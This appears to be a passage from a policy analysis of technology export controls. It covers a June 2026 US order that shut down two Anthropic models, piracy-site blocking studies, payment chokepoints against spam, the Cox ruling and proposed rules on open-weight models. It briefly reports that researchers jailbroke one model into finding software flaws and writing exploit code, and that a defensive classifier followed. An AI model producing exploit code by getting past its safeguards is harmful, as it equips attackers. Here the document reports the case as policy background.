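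The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that Huawei's suppliers need to make advanced chips, so the shortage of Chinese chips does not show that the performance limits on Nvidia's products were effective by themselves. Without the equipment controls, Chinese manufacturers might have replaced much of what Nvidia could not sell. Only a few suppliers make these machines, which are very hard to copy, so much of the effect that people attribute to the chip limits probably comes from the equipment controls.

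## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department had restricted exports of AI chips for years. In June 2026 it used export law against two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every user, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. No court decided whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

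### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

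The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or take the model down, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and says the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

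At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

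For people, "foreign" under the order means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Filtering customers by internet address would wrongly block an American working in Toronto and admit a Canadian visiting San Francisco. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for all customers that day.

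Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the order for both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

### What Anthropic changed

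Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. By the company's own figures, it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic then sends those requests to an older model.

The danger this removed may have been small. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write code to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. But Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If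 so, the case for a shutdown over the old safeguards is weaker.

According to Spencer Fane's summary, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was more specific, promising officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years, so the order was not responsible for all of this cooperation.

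Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. In June, the company and the government had no agreed way to judge that.

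Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition, and the exact terms of the commitments remain secret.

### The powers Lutnick used

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

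Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for that worry. But it found no precedent for using the regulation as the order did, to require licences for foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians, whatever they were doing.

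Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure, asking in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they understood the 2018 law to require. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. His answer explains the usual practice for such letters, but it doesn't settle whether the interim-control power has extra requirements.

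### Whether using a hosted model is an export

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that remote use of software was generally not an export. It gave this advice in three published opinions, summarised in Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. In 2009 the bureau decided that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export rules. In 2011 it added that a foreigner who maintains a cloud company's servers does not receive an export of the customers' data by doing that work. In 2014 it applied the same approach to programs that customers use online without downloading. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

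The rules for foreigners inside the United States are also hard to apply to a chatbot. Releasing controlled technology or source code to such a person is a "deemed export" to their home country, but the bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology was not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code.

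The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company that can use a model can extract much of what makes it valuable through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another one. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. The comparison is a good argument about what the current rules mean but a weaker one about what they should be, because a competitor who distils a model gains useful abilities without needing the original weights. Even so, because distillation takes so many questions, it would better justify watching heavy users than banning every foreigner.

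Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which can include hacking tools. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user a working attack program, that answer might be an export, but a harmless answer such as a recipe would not be. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

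The weights would be the easiest thing to control, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a rule requiring a licence only for weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic might also have relied on the published exclusion for Fable 5, which was available to the public, though it could not have done so for Mythos 5. The exclusion does not fit neatly, because the public could use Fable 5 but never received a copy. But the government would have had trouble arguing both that use counts as release and that a model with hundreds of millions of users was unpublished.

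Mayer Brown takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked power over remote use. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Together, the bureau's own opinions and the definition of a release make the order look vulnerable, at least as it applied to ordinary users.

### How companies and customers responded

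Anthropic complied with the order while lobbying officials. It publicly called the order a misunderstanding the day it arrived, and its technical staff met with officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Negotiation was probably quicker than a lawsuit, and Anthropic had recently filed for a stock-market listing.

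A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in *Bernstein*, the government changed course before judges had settled the main legal question.

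There was little evasion of the order, because customers had no copy of either model to keep using. They could only switch to another model, and foreign developers were eager to offer one.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and that the Japanese company Sakana AI followed with Fugu Ultra. They say all three announcements were responses to the American policy, but this is their inference, and the timing supports only part of it.

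Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The model has 753 billion weights, so Z.ai must have been training it long before the order. The company may have brought the launch forward to exploit the order, since 13 June was a Saturday and developers rarely release models at weekends. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* suggests that Z.ai was instead exploiting a separate complaint, that Anthropic had quietly restricted how AI researchers could use its models. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", which would have appealed to customers in either case.

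The link is clearer for Sakana's advertising. In *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI mentions the order and promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But nearly 500 people had already tested the product, so the order can't be the reason it exists. Fugu Ultra is also a hosted service that passes work to other companies' models, and a new export order could cut off some of them. For Rio's model, Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence beyond the date.

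### Emergency power, trust and arbitrariness

Kessler presented the export order as proof that the government can act. A separate presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers show powerful models to officials up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed to this anyway, but it had just seen officials shut down a competitor's best models.

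Critics think the order damaged trust in American services. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the shutdown cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, and several European politicians called for their countries to rely less on American AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Even if he is right, a foreign hospital or bank would have reason to worry, because it lost access regardless of what Washington intended. Still, speeches and advertisements are weak evidence that many customers left.

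The complaint that the order was arbitrary has better support. Lutnick published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and he did not restrict other companies' models that, by Anthropic's tests, could do the same things. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which encouraged suspicion that a grudge was behind it. Kessler said the Commerce Department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but the department has not published that evaluation. Anthropic itself objected to the procedure. It says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

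The order could have been effective as an emergency measure and still badly justified. It showed that a government can get a hosted model switched off within hours when one company under its jurisdiction controls all the copies. It is less clear how long such an order would last against a company willing to go to court, since Anthropic preferred to negotiate and the government gave way in under three weeks.

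Americans lost access partly because Anthropic had so little notice. With several months, it could have asked customers for proof of citizenship or residence and kept serving those who qualified. Even then, many people would dislike showing a passport to use a chatbot, and businesses would have to sort their own staff by nationality. A rule based on nationality could therefore drive away some Americans it was not meant to affect.

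## Which enforcement designs held up

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order on the day it arrived, while many people who published encryption code online ignored the export rules throughout the 1990s. The responses differed partly because the two rules worked in different ways. The table sorts the seven cases by design, and some appear twice because governments combined designs. The Tornado Cash sanctions, for example, worked mainly through exchanges and website hosts, while prosecutors pursued the founders.

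| Design | Legal survival | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Encryption controls: government loosened them in 2000, before a final ruling. Gun files: a narrower federal rule remains | Encryption controls: high among companies, low among people who gave code away. Gun files: Defense Distributed refuses foreign customers | Encryption controls: delayed strong encryption in ordinary software. Gun files: unknown |
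| Required design feature | Clipper: voluntary, so no court test. British notice to Apple: challenge pending | Clipper: one manufacturer, few buyers. British notice: Apple withdrew the feature | Clipper: almost none. British notice: Apple can still unlock new users' backups; benefit to police unpublished |
| Ban on tools | Section 1201: appeals courts upheld it in 2001 and 2024 | Section 1201: high among visible American companies, low among volunteers and foreign sellers | Section 1201: kept copying out of ordinary DVD players, but tools stayed easy to find |
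| Duty on operators of services | June 2026 order: lifted after 18 days, no ruling. Tornado Cash prosecutions: two convictions, both under challenge | June 2026 order: complete, the same day. Tornado Cash prosecutions: founders had kept the service running | June 2026 order: stopped all use, including by Americans. Tornado Cash prosecutions: could not close the pools |
| Duty on intermediaries | Tornado Cash sanctions: an appeals court rejected them in 2024 | Tornado Cash sanctions: fast among exchanges and hosts, partial among block producers | Tornado Cash sanctions: use fell by more than 70 per cent |
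| Control of hardware | Chip limits: in force, with frequent changes | Chip limits: many legal sales of redesigned chips, some smuggling | Chip limits: China has less computing power, but its models kept improving |
| Notice or reporting | 2000 encryption rule: in force, narrower since 2021 | 2000 encryption rule: apparently common, but nobody has counted | 2000 encryption rule: unclear |

A rule's record in court is a poor guide to its effect. Section 1201 has the best court record of the seven cases, yet anyone who wanted a tool for copying DVDs could find one. The Treasury lost in court over Tornado Cash, but most users had left by then. The two fastest-acting rules also affected Americans who used Anthropic's models and Tornado Cash users with honest reasons for wanting privacy, though neither group was the target.

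Most entries in the effect column are based on judgement, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the rule. Researchers have more closely measured two other kinds of enforcement through intermediaries: blocking pirate websites and refusing card payments.

### Blocking pirate sites

British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate websites since 2011. The sites and their files stay online, but the providers' customers can't reach them without a workaround. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares three rounds of blocking. Providers with about 98 per cent of the market blocked The Pirate Bay alone in 2012, 19 video sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014.

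The data came from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people from three months before the blocks to three months after. Almost everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. They assumed that, without the blocks, both groups' visits to legal services would have changed at the same rate.

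Visits to paid services such as Netflix rose by an extra 1.04 per cent for each monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites before the block. Someone who had made ten such visits a month would therefore have increased their visits to paid services by about 11 per cent more than someone who had made none (1.0104¹⁰ ≈ 1.11).

Across all affected users, the 2014 blocks raised visits to legal services by 7 to 12 per cent. The 12 per cent figure includes only people who stayed in the study for all seven months. The 2013 blocks raised visits to legal services by 8 per cent. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone caused no lasting increase, because its users went to other pirate sites or used virtual private networks, which made them appear to be in another country.

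The change was small in absolute terms. After the 2014 blocks, affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to legal services. The blocks accounted for only 0.16 to 0.25 visits a month, or one extra visit every four to six months.

Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked because finding another pirate site and learning to use it takes effort. The 2013 results partly support this. Some of the blocked sites listed links to films on file-hosting sites. Visits to the file-hosting sites that were still available fell, but visits to torrent sites, which the blocked sites did not link to, did not. If people had simply become more afraid of the law, visits to both should have fallen.

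The number of blocked sites may not fully explain why the 2012 block did less. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost The Pirate Bay that May had fewer good legal services to switch to than people who lost their usual sites in 2013 or 2014.

A later study, *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025), points the same way. It examined what 2,557 Brazilians did after police shut down one pirate site, MegafilmesHD, in November 2015. Affected users visited similar pirate sites 20 per cent more, but they also visited Netflix 6 per cent more. MegafilmesHD was unusually convenient, with a Portuguese interface, and drew about 60 million visits a month. Removing one site can evidently matter if it is hard to replace and people have a legal service to turn to. Students and unemployed people were less likely to move to Netflix, probably because of the price.

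TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports what Danaher and other researchers found when they repeated the British analysis in India and Brazil. Visits to legal sites rose by 8.1 per cent after India blocked 380 sites in December 2019, and by 3.1 per cent after it blocked 173 more in September 2020. They rose by 5.2 per cent after Brazil blocked 174 sites in July 2021, but visits to pirate sites that remained open rose too.

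The consistency is encouraging, but these studies share a method, a lead researcher and a funder. The Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for site blocking, gives unrestricted funds to the research centre behind them. The researchers say the association has no control over their findings. The 2013 British data covered only ten groups of users, and the rise in legal visits fell just short of statistical significance under a stricter test (p = 0.08).

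A more serious limit is that the British and MegafilmesHD studies followed people for only about three months after enforcement. TorrentFreak mentions two other studies in which the effects faded, one of a single German-language site and one of more than two dozen sites in Italy. It is also easier to change the habits of people looking for a film to watch than those of smugglers who expect to make millions.

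### The banks behind spam

Card payments are harder to replace than websites. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything spam sellers needed to make a sale. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and identified the businesses behind the shops it advertised. They then bought herbal and over-the-counter medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, using prepaid Visa cards whose issuer could tell them which bank had received each payment.

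The 76 purchases with payment records went through 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods.

The banks were a chokepoint because they were few and hard to replace. One company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised web addresses, but a seller who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the sellers for four months and found that many changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

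"Click Trajectories" proposed that American banks stop their cardholders' payments to the few banks that served spammers, as had already happened with some online gambling. The paper did not test what would happen if the banks refused the payments. It also had to assume that shops belonging to one business used the same bank, although its test purchases mostly supported this.

Owners of well-known brands tried something similar. They made test purchases from shops selling counterfeits, identified the merchant accounts and complained to the card networks. Krebs on Security (2012) reported on research suggesting that this could do more against such sellers than tougher piracy laws. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), an industry group, claims in *RogueBlock* that its programme has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites. But the account total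 would include the same seller repeatedly if they opened a new account after each closure, and it doesn't measure sales.

Sellers adapted, too. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a summary of a conference talk, describes specialist firms that emerged to process cards for counterfeiters despite the complaints. *ScamMagnifier* found 46,746 fraudulent shopping sites between May 2023 and June 2024. Its test purchases led to 5,278 merchant accounts, so fraudulent sellers still had access to card payments on a large scale.

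Even so, payments remain one of the harder things for these sellers to replace. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews later studies of online crime and also finds that accounts, web traffic and computers are cheap, while ways of collecting money are scarce and slow to expand.

### What *Cox* changed for intermediaries

A government can order an intermediary to act, as British courts did with internet providers. It can also make the intermediary liable for what its customers do, hoping that the threat of damages will lead it to act without an order. On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court greatly weakened that threat in copyright law.

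Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared songs illegally. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), and argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

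All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that knowing some customers will infringe is no longer enough to make a company liable for contributory infringement. The copyright owner must prove that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. In 2005, the Court found that the file-sharing company Grokster had encouraged infringement by advertising to users of Napster, an earlier service that people used mainly to share copyrighted music. Cox had done nothing similar, and internet access has many lawful uses.

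Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have abandoned a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, which could make a company liable for infringement it knew about and materially contributed to. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept a broader rule, and warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA provision that protects them from damages if they disconnect repeat infringers. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the majority misdescribed earlier cases and stretched the ordinary meaning of "intent", but they caution critics not to overlook the broader context.

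Even after the ruling, a company can still be liable if it profits directly from customers' infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Cox escaped that kind of liability in a lower court because it charged a flat monthly fee, whatever customers did online. A company that earned a share of each illegal sale would be more likely to be liable. The ruling also doesn't affect the section 1201 ban on supplying circumvention tools, because a company that sells one breaks the law itself.

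*Cox* also does not prevent Congress from giving intermediaries new duties. The majority wrote that Congress normally says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, and the Congressional Research Service lists ways to amend the copyright statute. Roman Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* in the Tornado Cash case, but the jury convicted Storm under a criminal law that Congress wrote for businesses that move money. The ruling matters most where lawmakers have imposed no explicit duty and hope that fear of lawsuits will make companies police their customers. That approach is now unlikely to work for copyright in America, and the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to protect AI companies as well as internet providers.

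### Conditions for compliance and effect

Whether a company obeyed depended most on its commercial interests. DVD manufacturers and Microsoft had future sales to protect, and even Defense Distributed screens its customers. But commercial interests can also favour breaking a rule, as the smuggling alleged in the Supermicro case suggests. Companies are most likely to obey a rule when doing so is better for business or, as with the e-mail notices for encryption code, takes almost no effort.

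A rule is easier to enforce when only a few companies make the product, as with chipmaking machines, as long as customers can't get what they want elsewhere. The Clipper chip also had only one main producer, but buyers could use ordinary encryption software instead.

Easy copying weakens most rules, but less so when the copy needs something else to be useful. Tornado Cash's code was little use without other people's deposits, and a spammer with a perfect copy of a shop's website still needed a bank to take payments. Governments and companies can put pressure on whatever users continue to need, which for a hosted model is the model itself.

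Legal alternatives can support a rule or undermine it. People who lost access to a pirate site could switch to Netflix, which was what the film studios wanted. Telephones without the Clipper chip were also legal, but every sale of one worked against the FBI's goal. Lawmakers should therefore ask whether the most convenient legal substitute serves the purpose of their rule.

Foreign supply usually takes time to matter. It did little to change American encryption policy until the end of the 1990s, but foreign developers advertised substitutes within days of the June 2026 order. A government that relies on controlling its own companies needs to know how good foreign products are now and how soon they will be good enough for most customers.

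### Results that do not fit easily

Six conditions can explain almost any outcome in seven cases after the fact, so the results that don't fit deserve more weight than those that do.

The American export controls on encryption are the hardest case to explain, because most foreign customers of American companies used weak encryption for years even though strong encryption was easy to copy and to get abroad. The best explanation is that few people change the software that comes with their computer. British studies of website blocking support this, since a little extra trouble changed some people's habits even though every pirated film was still online.

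When copying is easy, there is good reason to expect determined people to evade a rule, but less reason to expect everyone to. Whether it is enough for most people to comply depends on the harm. A film studio can do well if most customers pay, but widespread compliance would not be enough to prevent a disaster that a single person with the forbidden tool could cause.

Courts upheld the ban on circumvention tools even as the tools spread. None of the six conditions predicts how judges will rule. Courts can uphold an ineffective rule or strike down an effective one, because they mostly ask whether lawmakers had the power to make the rule and wrote it carefully enough.

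The effects of a rule can also outlast it, as the export-grade encryption that FREAK and Logjam exploited in 2015 showed.

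## What the cases predict for rules on open-weight models

As of early December 2026, American and European companies can lawfully publish the weights of their AI models, and American businesses can lawfully download and use Chinese ones. US officials have considered several ways to restrict the Chinese models. The earlier cases suggest that cloud providers and large businesses would obey a restriction, but that it would do little to stop criminals from getting copies.

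### The law in late 2026

The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but it exempted all open-weight models, however powerful. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Some American closed models would therefore have become exempt whenever someone released a better open model, presumably even a Chinese one. In the 1990s, by contrast, President Clinton had told officials to ignore the availability of foreign encryption products when controlling encryption exports.

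The rule never had any practical effect, because the Commerce Department announced two days before companies had to comply that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in force, although officials were acting as if they had already repealed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. The repeal also deleted the export category for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

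A later government could bring back the control without much new law. Offering software for download abroad has long counted as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The exclusion for published material protects developers who post weights publicly, but the government could withhold it from weights, as it once did from encryption software.

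For now the White House relies on cooperation. The presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing. It did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The administration has not published the resulting framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review and that the framework does not restrict open models after release.

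The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties. A developer who publishes weights under a free licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply it to companies that build on the model. The developer must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a compute threshold. Developers of the largest models, open or closed, therefore have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences make large users negotiate separate terms.

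### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The company acknowledged that the model did not match the best closed models overall, but it was far cheaper. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Americans need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the Entity List.

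Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had discussed similar ideas in 2025: adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, publishing a security warning, using supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, and making American companies that hosted those models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation stopped all four plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared.

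Adding a developer to the Entity List probably would not cut off American access to its published weights, though one of Axios' sources said it effectively would. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, yet the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to an article on Just Security. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation.

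On 24 July technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers could find flaws in open models that closed developers might miss.

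More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Many of them would profit from wide use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Kimi. OpenAI's signature was more surprising, because it came within days of Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which on 22 July had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open models. Companies' public positions are evidently a poor guide to what they will do.

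Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were a public good. Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, perhaps in secret, which a ban on published models would not prevent. Amodei also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but thought a ban on business use would miss them too, since they are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies. Amodei instead supported tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

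The chairmen of two House committees were more worried about dependence. Their November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

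Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen did not recommend a general ban on business use, although their comparison with Huawei could support one.

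### How weights compare with encryption code

Model weights share the traits that let encryption code spread despite the old export rules. Every copy is perfect, foreigners make competitive versions, and nobody can take back a public release. Limiting a release to selected users may not prevent the spread either. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but someone put them on a file-sharing network about a week after their release.

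Foreign supply is also more deliberate than it was in the 1990s. The House report says that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds support developers who lose money. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI and produce data for improving it. China therefore has reasons to keep releasing open models even if Americans stop downloading them.

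Open-weight models differ from the earlier cases in ways that mostly help regulators. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and running one takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, about 4 per cent, for each piece of text, but the computers running it must keep all of them available. Most people who want to use it therefore need a company with a data centre to run it for them.

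File size is less of an obstacle. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes over a 100-megabit connection would take about 31 hours, which is slow but possible. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has 27 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, it would fill 13.5 gigabytes, download in 18 minutes over the same connection, and run on a good gaming computer, so a rule that works against Kimi K3 could easily fail against Qwen.

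Most people also find open models through a few websites. Alibaba posted this one on Hugging Face, an American company, and on ModelScope, its own Chinese site. American officials could pressure Hugging Face but would have little influence over ModelScope.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that are already public. The November rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule follows this approach by requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could slow the next Chinese model but cannot affect copies of Kimi K3.

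### Bans on publishing and downloading

If the United States banned publishing the weights of its most capable models, large American developers would almost certainly obey. Microsoft and Netscape obeyed the encryption rules while they lobbied against them, and Meta and Nvidia have just as much to lose. This prediction would prove false if a major American company openly published a model that the ban covered. Someone would probably sue, since courts have not settled whether weights are speech, and officials might soften the rule before a final judgment, as they did during *Bernstein*.

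The ban would probably have much less effect on what people can get. As long as Chinese developers publish comparable models, it would mainly change whose models people download. The response of foreign developers to the June 2026 export order is better evidence for this than the encryption case, in which foreign products took years to matter. This prediction deserves only moderate confidence, because China might stop publishing too. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If both governments restricted access, the restriction could work until training became cheap enough for others to catch up, because there are few leading developers.

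A ban on downloading would be harder to enforce, because it would regulate millions of people instead of a few companies. Just Security's article says that a rushed ban on Chinese models is "bound to fail" because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The history of the DVD program DeCSS suggests that a ban would not stop determined users, since they could still find DeCSS easily after judges had banned it.

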